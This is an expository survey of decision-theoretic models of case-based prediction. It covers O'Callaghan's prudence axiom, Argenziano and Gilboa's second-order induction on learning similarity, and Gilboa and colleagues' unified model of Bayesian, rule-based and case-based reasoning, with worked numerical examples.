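O'Callaghan proves that a predictor who satisfies the diversity axiom over four or more eventualities has at least four case types. Four can be enough for any number of eventualities, because the axiom applies to only four at a time. An engine with ten pages and four case types can produce at most 10,366 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, and it may still satisfy the axiom. But having four or more types does not guarantee that the axiom holds. If a hundred types of search all favour page A over page B, the engine never ranks B above A, so it violates the axiom.

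### Three orders out of six

O'Callaghan replaces diversity with a much weaker condition. For any two eventualities, each must rank above the other given some database, and for any three, at least three of the six possible strict orders must occur across databases.

In practice, if three orders occur, so does a fourth. If all three pairs swapped at the same boundary, only two orders would occur, one the reverse of the other. If two of the boundaries differ, the third must differ from both, by transitivity, and three distinct boundaries divide the databases into at least four regions. The "crane" engine with two case types produces exactly four orders and meets the condition. The three theories of a coin that the diversity axiom excludes also meet it. The condition still excludes cases where one theory is a logical consequence of another.

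The condition can't be weakened to require only two orders. Suppose every pair of pages swaps order at the point where the two counts are equal. The list of numbers that compares any pair is then a multiple of (1, −1), but the rankings don't determine which multiple, so many different tables fit. With infinitely many eventualities, there may be no table that fits. In O'Callaghan's counterexample, the eventualities are the points of a square. When there are more cases of one type, the predictor ranks the points in dictionary order, by the first coordinate and then by the second to break ties. When there are more of the other type, she reverses that order, and when the numbers are equal, she ranks all the points equally. No assignment of real numbers to the points can reproduce the dictionary order on a square.

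### A case with no content

Prudence makes up for the missing experience by using a *free case*, a placeholder with no content that stands for an observation of some kind the predictor has never met. She imagines adding copies of it to her databases and considers how she might then rank three or four of the eventualities.

An *extension* is one complete way of doing this. It ranks the outcomes for every database that includes free cases and leaves the rankings for all other databases unchanged. The extension is *novel* if the free case does not behave exactly like a type she already has.

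An extension is *testworthy* if it meets two conditions. First, it satisfies completeness, combination and the Archimedean axiom, though it may contain cycles. Second, the free case alone ranks the eventualities in exactly the reverse of a strict order that some current database gives. For example, if the predictor's present cases can produce the order D, A, C, B, she has to consider a new case that gives the order B, C, A, D.

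A *perturbation* of an extension is another extension in which the free case alone gives the same ranking, while databases that mix free cases with old ones may give different rankings. It is *nondogmatic* if it produces at least as many strict orders as the extension it replaces. (The appendix to the paper prints this inequality the other way round, but the proofs use the version given here.)

*Prudence* requires that, for any three or four eventualities, every testworthy novel extension has a nondogmatic perturbation that satisfies all the basic axioms, including transitivity. In other words, the predictor can find a way to accommodate any opposing case she imagines.

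The reversed ranking matters because it provides a point where the boundaries between pairs meet. In the 2003 proof, diversity guarantees that they meet at positive counts, where databases lie. With two case types, the boundaries are rays from the origin and meet only at the empty database, where transitivity adds no constraint. Suppose a database ranks the pages D, A, C, B. Adding a case that reverses this ranking, with exactly the right strength for each pair, cancels the database's evidence and leaves all four pages tied, so every boundary passes through that point. The predictor imagines the crossings that a more experienced predictor would find in her data.

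A predictor with infinitely many case types may have no novel testworthy extension left to consider. Prudence then holds automatically, and O'Callaghan proves that full diversity holds too.

### The theorem

With an unlimited supply of every type of case, including free ones, the basic axioms, the three-orders condition and prudence all hold if and only if a support table produces the rankings and the table has two properties:

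- no row is dominated by another row, and
- no three rows lie on a straight line, so that $v(x,\cdot)$ never equals $\lambda v(y,\cdot) + (1-\lambda)v(z,\cdot)$ for any number $\lambda$.

O'Callaghan's theorem gives a table as unique as the one in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 2003 theorem, under much weaker conditions on the rows. The 2003 theorem rules out any row dominated by a weighted combination of up to three others, and no table with two columns and three or more rows can meet this condition. O'Callaghan's theorem requires checking pairs of rows for dominance and triples for alignment.

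The "crane" table has the rows (3, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 4). As points, these don't lie on a line, and none is at least as large as another in both columns, so the table meets the theorem's conditions. If B's row were (2, 2), halfway between the other two, all three pairs would swap order at the ratio 2, only two orders would remain and the theorem would not apply.

The weaker conditions are also easier to check. With $m$ eventualities and $n$ case types, O'Callaghan estimates that the work grows in proportion to $\binom{m}{3}n$ for his conditions and $\binom{m}{4}n^3$ for the older one. For 100 eventualities and ten case types, that is about 1.6 million steps compared with 3.9 billion. These figures cover checking an existing table, not the effort of being prudent, which he expects to be more demanding than satisfying the basic axioms.

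The proof shows that, when there are finitely many case types, prudence is equivalent to the additivity condition from the 2003 proof, $d_{xy}+d_{yz}=d_{xz}$. For three eventualities, the argument is a count of regions. Once an opposing case makes the boundaries meet, three linearly independent lists divide the databases into eight regions, one for each way of settling the three comparisons. Six regions give orders and two give cycles. If the lists are linearly dependent, there are six regions, and all of them give orders.

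### A threshold that fits no table

With two case types and three pages, any engine whose rankings are transitive and whose three thresholds differ fits some support table. This no longer holds in general with a fourth page. Suppose page D, a specialist site about the bird, gets a support of 0 from each type 1 search and 9 from each type 2 search. After *a* searches of type 1 and *b* of type 2, D scores 9b. It swaps places with A when a = 3b, with B when a = 4b and with C when a = 5b. A and B still swap when a = b, A and C when a = 2b, and B and C when a = 3b.

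Now take an engine that agrees with this table on five of the pairs but swaps A and D at a = 2.5b.

| Ratio of a to b | Order from the table | Order if A and D swap at 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | D, C, B, A | D, C, B, A |
| Between 1 and 2 | D, C, A, B | D, C, A, B |
| Between 2 and 2.5 | D, A, C, B | D, A, C, B |
| Between 2.5 and 3 | D, A, C, B | A, D, C, B |
| Between 3 and 4 | A, D, B, C | A, D, B, C |
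| Between 4 and 5 | A, B, D, C | A, B, D, C |
| Above 5 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The second engine gives a sensible ranking without cycles for every database, and it can produce one more order than the first. It satisfies the combination and Archimedean axioms because each pair of outcomes has a single threshold, but no support table can produce its rankings.

The defect is the same as with pages P to S. A and C swap places halfway between 1 and 3, and B and D halfway between 3 and 5, so the lists for A–B, B–C and C–D need equal weight. They add up to (1, −1) + (1, −3) + (1, −5) = (3, −9), so the other five thresholds determine that the A–D threshold is 3.

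### What happens when a third type arrives

The second engine looks fine if we consider only the two known types of search. But suppose some users want a page covering both meanings. Their searches alone rank the pages B, C, A, D, the reverse of the order given by nine type 1 searches and four type 2 searches. We can add a third column for these searches to the engine that follows the table.

| Page | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
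| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Adding the new searches changes none of this engine's old rankings, creates no cycles, and raises the number of strict orders it can produce from 6 to 17.

Suppose the second engine also uses these numbers for every pair except A and D. We then only have to choose $h$, the number of type 1 searches that one new search is worth when comparing A with D. With $n$ new searches, A leads D when $a + hn > 2.5b$.

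At the counts (7, 3, 1), pages A, B and D all have a score of 27. The engine therefore ties A with B and B with D, and transitivity requires it to tie A with D, which gives 7 + h = 7.5 and so h = 0.5. At (11, 5, 2), pages A, C and D all have a score of 45. The same reasoning requires 11 + 2h = 12.5, or h = 0.75, so no value of h meets both requirements.

If the engine's designer picks 0.5, the counts (27, 12, 5) produce a cycle. A beats C by 111 to 110 and C beats D by 110 to 108, but D beats A because 27 + 2.5 is less than 30. Page B ranks first, but no page can be ranked second. If the designer picks 0.75, the cycle occurs instead at (34, 15, 5), where D beats B by 135 to 133, B beats A by 133 to 132, and A beats D because 34 + 3.75 is more than 37.5.

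Freeing the other five pairs from the third column doesn't fix the engine. On a plot of $a/b$ against $n/b$, each pair's boundary is a straight line that starts at its old threshold. The six lines divide the quadrant into one region, plus one for each line, plus one for each point where two lines cross and two for each point where three cross. With h = 0.5 this makes 19 regions. Eighteen correspond to strict orders, and the other contains the databases with the cycle.

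Suppose the engine must avoid cycles altogether. The new searches favour B and C over A, so the A–B and A–C lines slope up and the other four slope down. The A–B line starts below the B–C line, so the two must cross, and the A–C line has to pass through the same point or a cycle appears. The same reasoning applies to the triples A, B, D and A, C, D. If the three lines for B, C and D share a point, all six lines must pass through it, which leaves 12 regions. Otherwise those three lines must not cross each other at all, which leaves at most 16. Either way the engine has fewer than the 18 orders it had with the cycle, so it is not prudent. Its designer has to move the old A–D threshold to 3, accept cycles, or limit how the new searches can change the rankings.

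### How much the test can detect

O'Callaghan calls this test robust because a predictor who never checks for new cases has zero probability of passing it by luck. In the example, a table for four pages and two case types has eight entries. Three are arbitrary, one for the common scale and one for each column's constant, which leaves five free numbers. Six thresholds set independently have six free numbers, so they fit a table only if the sixth takes the one value that the other five allow.

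The same precision makes the test hard to use in practice. A person whose A–D threshold is 2.99 fails, just like one whose threshold is 2.5, although no plausible questionnaire could tell 2.99 from 3. To use the test on people or working search engines, we would need a tolerance for small errors, which the theorem doesn't provide.

A predictor might also reasonably ask why she should prepare for new types, since they may never arrive and she can revise her thresholds if one does. O'Callaghan answers that preparing is worthwhile when revising a model on the spot is difficult. Statisticians often test a model by leaving out an actual case and checking whether the model can predict it from the rest, whereas his predictor adds a hypothetical case. She can do this while no new types are arriving.

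### The bond market maker

His main example of costly revision is a market maker in zero-coupon government bonds, which pay a fixed sum on one date and nothing before. The eventualities are dates, and the question is which of two dates will have the higher price. Each case is a block of past market data.

Let $a^{(x,y)}$ be the factor by which money grows between dates $x$ and $y$ at the rates she quotes. Her prices allow no arbitrage, meaning no riskless profit at her expense, exactly when

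$$\log a^{(x,y)} = \log a^{(x,z)} + \log a^{(z,y)}$$

for all dates. Suppose she quotes 2% for the first year and 3% for the second. Money then grows by 1.02 × 1.03 = 1.0506 over the two years. If she separately quotes 4% a year for a two-year loan, the factor is 1.0816. A trader can borrow for one year at 2%, fix the second year's borrowing at 3% in advance, lend for two years at 4% and keep about 0.031 for each unit borrowed.

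The no-arbitrage equation is the additivity condition again, with dates in place of pages. O'Callaghan proves that, given the three-orders condition and finitely many case types, the market maker is prudent if and only if her rankings agree with a bond price of the form

$$B(x,D) = \prod_{c \in D}\left(1+r_c^{\{0,x\}}\right)^{-x/|D|},$$

where $r_c^{\{0,x\}}$ is the yield from today to date $x$ that she infers from case $c$. The price is a geometric average over the cases in the database $D$, and it is free of arbitrage for every database she could form by resampling. An imprudent market maker may look consistent on all her past data and become exposed to arbitrage when a new kind of market event arrives.

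This is the most substantial of the applications, but it can't supply the level of interest rates, which the predictor has to get from somewhere else. Doubling the logarithm of every growth factor leaves all the rankings unchanged, so they can't distinguish a yield of 2% from one of about 4%.

The other limit comes from the condition that either of two eventualities can rank above the other. For any two dates, the market maker's data must contain at least one block in which the yield between them was negative. O'Callaghan connects this with the spread of negative interest rates in the years before he wrote. A market maker who has seen only positive yields always ranks the earlier date's price higher, so the theorem doesn't cover her, although she needs arbitrage-free prices just as much.

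### Start-ups, false news and memory damage

O'Callaghan suggests other applications in the paper but does not test them. On start-ups, he says that inexperience is a barrier to entering a market, and that a new firm overcomes it either by learning from its mistakes or by being prudent. He presents no data on firms and says that many factors will determine which route prevails.

The remark on false news starts from a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, which found that false stories spread further and faster than true ones on Twitter. Testworthy extensions involve rankings opposite to the predictor's own, so O'Callaghan suggests that information far from what we already believe has a value of its own. A false story might attract a prudent person because it saves her the effort of imagining a very different world. But Vosoughi and colleagues did not measure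 whether people who shared the stories were testing their own models. A prudent person can also consider an opposing case without sharing or believing it.

The evidence on memory is closer to the theory. Enkavi and colleagues (2017) asked people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory, to choose between pairs of chocolate bars. Their choices were significantly more likely to form cycles, although they produced no cycles when ranking numbers. O'Callaghan treats these patients as inexperienced predictors who have to construct their preferences on the spot. This fits an older experiment by Bradbury and Ross (1990), in which people were more likely to make intransitive choices between unfamiliar objects.

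He then divides the 16 data points into three groups. Two have less than 5% damage and fewer than 5% intransitive choices, twelve have between 5% and 25% damage and between 5% and 10% intransitive choices, and two have more of both. He matches these groups, in that order, to predictors with all six orders of any three eventualities, predictors with at least three of them, and predictors with fewer. However, he drew these lines after seeing the data, and the most severe group contains only two points. He also acknowledges that this literature does not directly test his model. The patients were choosing what they liked, not judging what was likely, and the experimenters did not control which past cases they could draw on.

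## The view that similarity must itself be learned from the cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem and O'Callaghan's both guarantee that a support table exists, but neither shows where its numbers come from. If the numbers reflect similarity, the predictor has to know which features make two cases similar, and past cases can help her learn that too.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Second-Order Induction*, illustrate this view with the example of judging a car's quality. A child may expect two red cars to be about equally good. An adult has seen good and bad cars in every colour, so she looks at the make. *First-order induction* is predicting a car's quality from similar cars, and *second-order induction* is learning that the make matters and the colour does not.

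The idea has support in psychology. In Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, people sort objects into categories by comparing them with remembered examples, giving each feature an attention weight. In experiments, people used different weights for different tasks and learned the weights that made their sorting most accurate. But these experiments concern sorting, and estimating a probability may be harder.

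### Testing a similarity function on the cases already held

The fullest account of how such learning could work is by Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, published in the journal PNAS. Their predictor chooses among similarity functions of the form

$$s_w(x,x') = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(x^j-x'^j)^2\Big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ describe two cases, $x^j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight on that feature. A weight of zero means that she ignores the feature. The larger the weight, the faster similarity falls as two cases differ on it, and an infinite weight leaves only exact matches. She then predicts with the similarity-weighted average from the house-price example. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (2019) uses a version with a single parameter, where zero gives the plain average of past outcomes and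 ever larger values approach the outcome of the most similar case. Two people can therefore make different predictions from the same data.

To choose the weights, the predictor leaves out each past case in turn and predicts it from the others:

$$\hat y_i = \frac{\sum_{k\neq i} s_w(x_k,x_i)\,y_k}{\sum_{k\neq i} s_w(x_k,x_i)}.$$

She averages the squared errors $(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$ and adds a fixed penalty $c$ for every feature with a positive weight. The penalty represents the effort of collecting and remembering information about one more feature. The best similarity function has the lowest total.

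Suppose she knows four cars, one red and one blue from each of two makes. Both cars of make A rate 8 for quality, and both of make B rate 4. If no remaining car resembles the one she left out, she predicts a default value of 6.

| Features that must match | Prediction for the red car of make A | Mean squared error | Total with a cost of 0.1 per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.33 | 7.11 | 7.11 |
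| Colour | 4 | 16 | 16.1 |
| Make | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Make and colour | 6 | 4 | 4.2 |

Matching on make alone gives the best result. Requiring colour to match as well makes the predictions worse even before we add the penalty, because it leaves every car in a group of its own. Putting a moderate weight on colour would leave the predictions no better and no worse, but it would add a penalty of 0.1.

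Sometimes no similarity function is best. Suppose four cases have a single feature with values 0, 1, 3 and 4, and their outcomes are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean squared error is 0.44 when the feature's weight is 0, 0.23 when it is 0.1 and 0.02 when it is 0.5. The error approaches zero as the weight grows but never reaches it. At an infinite weight no case matches any other, and the error jumps to at least 0.25. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore study near-optimal functions, whose total is within a small margin of the lowest value that can be approached.

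### Similarity as something to estimate

Gilboa and colleagues introduced the idea of fitting similarity to data into this literature in 2006. They first derived the house-price rule from the order, combination and Archimedean axioms plus an averaging axiom. The averaging axiom applies when all past cases have the same description, and it requires the predictor to rank values by how close they are to the plain average of the past values. Since the axioms leave the shape of the similarity function open, Gilboa and colleagues proposed estimating it, and they called the result the *empirical similarity*.

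They put the cases in order, rather than leaving out one at a time, and assume that each outcome equals the similarity-weighted average of the earlier outcomes plus a random error. They then choose the feature weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. This also lets them test whether a feature matters. The test is one-sided because a weight can't be negative, so at the 5% level a feature is taken to matter if its t-statistic exceeds 1.645. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an operation succeeds, they let the probability of success depend on the weighted frequency of earlier successes.

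The method treats past outcomes as if they were similarity-based estimates. Gilboa and colleagues defend this for market prices because a house will sell for what it is worth to buyers and sellers if they all agree on that amount. This defence doesn't apply to whether a patient survives an operation, where the method is only a way of fitting the data. Even in a market, the estimated similarity function describes the group. Gilboa and colleagues show that people who share the same information can be replaced by one representative person whose similarity function is the average of theirs, so prices may hide large differences between individuals.

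Lieberman (2010), in *Asymptotic Theory for Empirical Similarity Models*, showed that the estimated weights converge on the true ones as data accumulate, and derived the estimates' distribution in large samples. Lieberman and Phillips later extended this work to other time-series models and applied it to derivative pricing. These results all assume that the data come from a similarity-based process. Argenziano and Gilboa make weaker assumptions about where the data come from, and ask whether different people would arrive at the same similarity function.

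### Boiling water

Suppose the outcome depends on the features through some continuous rule $y=f(x)$, and the cases are independent draws that cover the whole range of the features. The predictor doesn't know the rule and need not suspect that there is one. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that if the number of features is fixed and she has enough cases, with probability close to 1 she can make her leave-one-out error as small as she likes by putting a large finite weight on every feature. If she keeps a low weight on a feature that affects the outcome, the error stays above some positive level however many cases she collects. So when the penalty for each feature used is small enough, every near-optimal similarity function uses all the features that affect the outcome and no others.

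The proof divides the space of possible descriptions into small cells. With enough observations, every cell contains at least two, so each left-out case has a close neighbour with nearly the same outcome, and large weights make the close neighbours dominate the average. One person may use a weight of 50 and another 500, but both average over cases very like the new one, so their predictions are nearly the same.

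Argenziano and Gilboa use the example of water's boiling point. Anyone can repeat the experiment as often as they like, and few conditions affect the result. People will therefore come to agree that water boils at 100 degrees, with a correction for air pressure, and that it doesn't matter who takes the measurement.

The proof also suggests that agreement is practical only when there are few relevant features. If each feature's range has to be cut into ten intervals, two features make 100 cells and six make a million, and each cell needs at least two observations. The theorem guarantees eventual agreement, but with a dozen relevant features, reaching it could take more data than anyone will ever have.

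### Revolutions

Predicting whether a revolution will succeed is a very different problem, because researchers cannot run experiments, have few past cases, and keep thinking of new military, economic and social factors that might matter. Argenziano and Gilboa model such problems by dropping the assumption of an underlying rule and letting the number of features grow quickly relative to the number of cases. They prove that, with probability close to 1, there are then two near-optimal functions that use different sets of features, but no near-optimal function that uses both sets.

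In a simplified example, ten past revolts, four of them successful, each have thousands of yes-or-no features assigned by coin toss. The chance that a given feature perfectly separates the successes from the failures is 1 in 512, so we should expect about ten such features among 5,000. Any one of them correctly predicts each past revolt from the other nine, so a historian who uses one has no reason to add a second. Two historians who rely on different features will disagree about the next revolt about half the time, each with complete certainty.

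The number of features needed grows very quickly with the number of past cases. With thirty past revolts the chance falls to about 1 in 537 million, and no historian has a list of that many features. But historians can combine features, and 100 features already make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Experts can also disagree even when no explanation fits the record perfectly, because two that fit moderately well can point in opposite directions. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that experts with the same evidence will disagree, but it doesn't show how much of their actual disagreement comes from this source.

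Argenziano and Gilboa argue that overfitting is less of a problem here than in regression. In a regression with more features than cases, some combination of features always fits perfectly. A similarity-based predictor can only predict an outcome from other outcomes. With just two cases, whose outcomes are 0 and 1, it predicts each from the other and is wrong by 1 both times, however many features it has. This protection weakens as cases accumulate. Once every outcome has others close to it, a feature that matches the outcomes by luck will fit as well as a real cause, as in the coin-toss example. Leaving out one case at a time doesn't reveal the coincidence, because the feature matches the outcomes in all the cases.

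Economic models usually assume that rational people with the same information hold the same beliefs, so they give everyone a common prior probability. Argenziano and Gilboa's results suggest that this assumption is reasonable for boiling water and much less so for revolutions. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2010) proposes defining objective probabilities as similarity-weighted frequencies, with the similarity function estimated from the data. Argenziano and Gilboa's results also bear on this definition, because it gives several objective probabilities for the same event where rival functions fit equally well. Gilboa and colleagues themselves think that objective probabilities are available only in some situations.

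### Why the best weights are hard to find

Even if there is only one best function, people may not find it. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that, for a given database and penalty per feature, deciding whether any choice of weights keeps the total below a given number is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed set of weights is easy, taking a number of steps proportional to $n^2m$ for $n$ cases and $m$ features. But a fast general method for finding the weights would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast solution.

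The proof converts set cover, a known NP-complete problem, into a prediction problem. Suppose a firm wants the smallest team of translators who together speak French, German and Spanish. Anna speaks French and German, Ben speaks German and Spanish, and Carla speaks only Spanish. We turn each translator into a feature and each language into two identical cases with outcome 1, then add two cases with no features and outcome 0.

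| Pair of identical cases | Anna | Ben | Carla | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| German | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spanish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the predictor uses only Anna's column, she makes errors because the Spanish cases look the same as the last pair, which has a different outcome. If she uses Anna's and Ben's columns, or Anna's and Carla's, every case matches another with the same outcome and none with a different outcome. In general, a set of columns predicts perfectly only if the translators in it cover all the languages. Argenziano and Gilboa set the penalty per feature so low that any error outweighs it, so the best set of columns is the smallest team that covers all the languages.

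This argument needs the cost to jump from zero to $c$ as soon as a weight becomes positive. If the cost rose smoothly with the weight, the proof would fail, and Argenziano and Gilboa say that the theorem might then be false. The result also concerns the hardest databases and large numbers of features. With 20 features there are about a million sets to compare, which a computer can manage. With 50 there are about a million billion. People who can't compare them all will settle for a set that is good enough, and different people may settle on different sets.

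### One revolt that changed which revolts were similar

Second-order induction can also explain why a single precedent sometimes has a large effect. *Similarity Nash Equilibria in Statistical Games* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2023) gives the collapse of the Soviet bloc as an example. Revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had failed. The Soviet Union then adopted Glasnost, a policy of greater openness, and in 1989 Poland broke free. The question was whether Glasnost made the earlier failures irrelevant or mattered no more than the name of the Soviet leader.

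In this model a feature either counts fully or not at all. If the period counts, the predictor uses only past cases from the same period. If there are none, she predicts one half, where success is 1 and failure is 0.

| Revolt left out | Outcome | Prediction if the period is ignored | Squared error | Prediction if the period counts | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary, 1956 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
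| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Poland, 1989 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | | 0.25 |

The period matters because including it lowers the total error from 1.5 to 0.25. In forecasting the next revolt, a Hungarian in 1989 who ignored the period would count one success in three attempts, while one who considered it would count one success in one attempt. Since people are more willing to join a revolt they expect to succeed, the more hopeful forecast also helped the revolt succeed. If Poland's revolt had failed, ignoring the period would have given no error, and Glasnost would have seemed irrelevant.

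Poland's success changed how much the older revolts mattered, which is why a predictor who is still learning similarity can violate the combination axiom. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that people predict all the time but revise their similarity judgments only occasionally, so axioms that assume a fixed similarity function hold approximately between revisions.

Argenziano and Gilboa extend the result to longer histories, with at least three successes and three failures before the new period. One case from the new period makes the period count only if its outcome is the one that used to be rarer. Two or more cases are always enough if they all have the same outcome. *Learning What is Similar* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) gives the example of a racegoer who sees a green horse for the first time. If most horses are ordinary and the green one is too, she will forget about the colour, but if it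 is very fast, she will look out for green horses.

How much a single surprise matters depends partly on the default prediction of one half. Suppose the history contains ten failures and three successes, and the first revolt of a new period succeeds. The total error is 3.31 if we ignore the period and 2.96 if we count it. If the default were the success rate in the earlier cases, 3 in 13, counting the period would give 3.30, barely less than ignoring it. If the default were zero, counting it would give 3.71, so the period would not count. Argenziano and Gilboa's result therefore relies on people treating success and failure as equally likely in an unfamiliar situation. With only the three revolts in the table, the period would count even if the default were zero, since the error would be 1 if we count it and 1.5 if we ignore it.

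In this model, early failures make it harder for a new leader to set herself apart. Given the same ten failures and three successes, people treat her as different immediately if her first attempt succeeds. If she fails once, she needs three successes before they do, and after two failures she needs four. Argenziano and Gilboa have in mind a dean who wants to enforce rules that earlier deans ignored, or a central banker who wants to stop inflation.

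They apply the same reasoning to currencies. In 1980 Israel replaced the lira with the shekel, worth ten liras, without changing its fiscal policy, and inflation spiralled. In 1985 it introduced the new shekel, worth a thousand old ones, and also cut its budget, and inflation came down. They argue that people learned from what happened next whether the new currency marked a new era. But the budget cuts could have reduced inflation by themselves, so the two episodes are weak evidence that people's sense of similarity changed.

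### One election that made a feature stop counting

A precedent can also remove a feature from judgments of similarity. Before Barack Obama's election in 2008, none of the 11 American presidents since the Second World War had been black, and afterwards one of 12 had been. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) think that this small change in frequency doesn't capture the importance of the event. On their account, people had treated race as relevant to whether a candidate could win, and one success was enough to make them stop.

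Their cases are the people who sought the Democratic or Republican nomination, and they guess that about ten white candidates lost for each one who won. They prove that one black candidate's success makes race irrelevant if the number of earlier black candidates, all unsuccessful, is at most one more than this ratio, rounded down. Suppose 110 white candidates had lost, 11 had won and 8 black candidates had lost. Before 2008 the total squared error is 10.22 if we ignore race and 10.17 if we count it, so race counts. After Obama's victory the totals are 11.06 and 11.29, so race no longer counts. The estimated chance for the next black candidate rises from zero to about 9%, the rate for all candidates. If 40 black candidates had lost before him, race would still count after his victory.

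Before 2008, considering race lowers the total error by only half a percent, because most candidates of any race lose and a forecaster who ignores race is nearly as accurate. In the 2019 model, a penalty of 0.001 per feature would make race irrelevant before Obama had run, although few Americans would have said that it was. The example works only if there is no penalty for considering race. It also assumes a ratio of losers to winners and uses no data on what voters believed.

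The approach explains how a precedent can help people who don't resemble the person who set it. If the predictor stops counting race, the estimated chance of an American-born candidate of Chinese descent rises, although he is no more similar to Obama than a white candidate is. Many people also concluded from Obama's victory that a woman might now win. The model can't reproduce that inference, because the predictor learns nothing from his victory about whether gender matters. The predictor would have to treat race and gender as similar features, since both have been grounds for discrimination, and Argenziano and Gilboa leave similarity between features to future work.

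## The view that prediction needs theories as well as cases

Many theorists think prediction needs more than a measure of similarity, fixed or learned, between the present problem and past ones. A similarity-weighted average can't follow even a steady trend. Similarity is also no help with a problem that resembles nothing in memory, yet an engineer can work out the load a new type of bridge will bear. On this view, people use cases mainly to learn general rules, and then predict from the rules.

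In the Bayesian account, a state of the world is a complete history, covering every observation from the first period to the last. Before observing anything, the predictor chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible histories. Each observation rules out the histories that contradict it, and Bayes's rule rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to one. The probability of an outcome is then the total probability of the remaining histories in which that outcome comes next.

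Suppose a predictor watches a light. She gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the rule that it is always on and spreads the rest evenly over all on-off sequences, as if a fair coin decided each period. After ten periods with the light on, the coin-toss sequences that still fit have a total prior probability of 0.999/1,024, or about 0.00098. That is slightly less than the rule's 0.001, so the rule's probability is now 51%, and it rises to 99.9% after twenty periods. A more sceptical predictor who gives the rule one in a million at first reaches 51% after twenty periods and 99.9% after thirty.

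Any such record also fits the rule that the light stays on until tomorrow and is then off for good. Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, prove that a Bayesian expects to overcome her doubts about whether nature follows a law, and which one, exactly when her probabilities are countably additive. This means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this condition, she could give 0.2 to "always on" and 0.1 to "on until some date, then off for good", but zero to each particular date. No number of days with the light on would rule out any of that 0.1, so her confidence in "always on" could never exceed two thirds.

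Even this predictor becomes nearly certain that the light will stay on for the next 1,000 periods. If she kept expecting at least a 1% chance of a break in each block of 1,000, the probability of an unbroken run would shrink towards zero, but she has given it a probability of at least 0.2. Pomatto and Sandroni prove that the same is true of every coherent prior that gives a pattern some probability.

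### One model for histories, rules and cases

The unified model of Gilboa and colleagues includes this account as a special case. In their example, an analyst predicts each year whether the price of oil will rise, knowing whether demand and conflict in the Middle East have risen. A *conjecture* is any set of complete histories, and the analyst gives each conjecture a weight. Her prediction takes three steps.

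1. She discards every conjecture that the record has refuted, meaning that none of its histories fits what has happened.
2. She sets aside every conjecture that allows both outcomes this year.
3. For each outcome, she adds up the weights of the remaining conjectures that imply it, and she ranks the outcomes by these totals.

Gilboa and colleagues compare the conjectures to experts. The analyst listens to all of them, trusts some more than others, and dismisses an expert after one mistake.

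| Mode of reasoning | Example of a conjecture | When it affects the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | Demand and the price rise every year, and conflict never does | Every year, until the record departs from it |
| Rule-based | Whenever conflict rises, so does the price | Years when conflict rises, until one counterexample |
| Case-based | If conflict rises in both year 3 and year 20, the price moves the same way in both | Year 20 only |

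If all the weight is on single histories, discarding the refuted ones gives the same ranking as Bayes's rule, because it leaves out only the rescaling. In the case-based version, a conjecture linking two years has a weight equal to their similarity, which the analyst may reduce according to how many years separate them, and the result is kernel classification.

Some reasoning fits more than one row. Gilboa and colleagues imagine someone who expects the next American president to be the candidate most like John F. Kennedy. This reasoning is both a comparison with a past case and a simple rule.

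The Bayesian cannot give weight to a set of histories without dividing that weight among them. Suppose the price can rise, stay flat or fall, and the analyst gives a weight of 1 to "rise", 2 to "fall" and 3 to "rise or flat". She then ranks "rise or flat", with a total of 4, above "flat or fall", with 2. But if we remove "flat" from both, she ranks "fall" above "rise", by 2 to 1. No probabilities can produce both rankings, because removing the same outcome from both sides would subtract the same amount from each and leave their order unchanged.

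### Why the Bayesian share can shrink

Suppose an analyst observes one yes-or-no outcome a year and has no idea how it arises. She spreads 99% of her weight evenly over complete histories and puts the other 1% on case-based conjectures such as "year 20 will turn out like year 7". The conjectures about year $t$ have a total weight of $0.01/(t(t+1))$, which adds up to 0.01 over all years. Each observation refutes half of the surviving histories, but a conjecture about year 20 cannot be tested until that year.

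| Years observed | Weight of surviving histories (millionths) | Weight of cases bearing on the next outcome (millionths) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 30,938 | 333 |
| 10 | 967 | 91 |
| 15 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 24 |

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the Bayesian share tends to zero on every possible record, provided that the weights are not too uneven. For the prior, this means that the ratio between the probabilities of two records of the same length can grow no faster than some power of that length. The share falls through the same process by which a Bayesian learns. As other histories drop out, the true history becomes more probable, but the group as a whole loses weight.

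An example in *A Unified Model of Induction* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2009) makes the result less strange. In it, many experts in 1925 forecast the Dow Jones index for the next hundred years. Each Bayesian expert predicts the whole path, and by 2008 nearly all of their forecasts have turned out wrong. Another expert claims only that 2008 will be like 1929. She has made no mistakes, because she made no claims about the other years.

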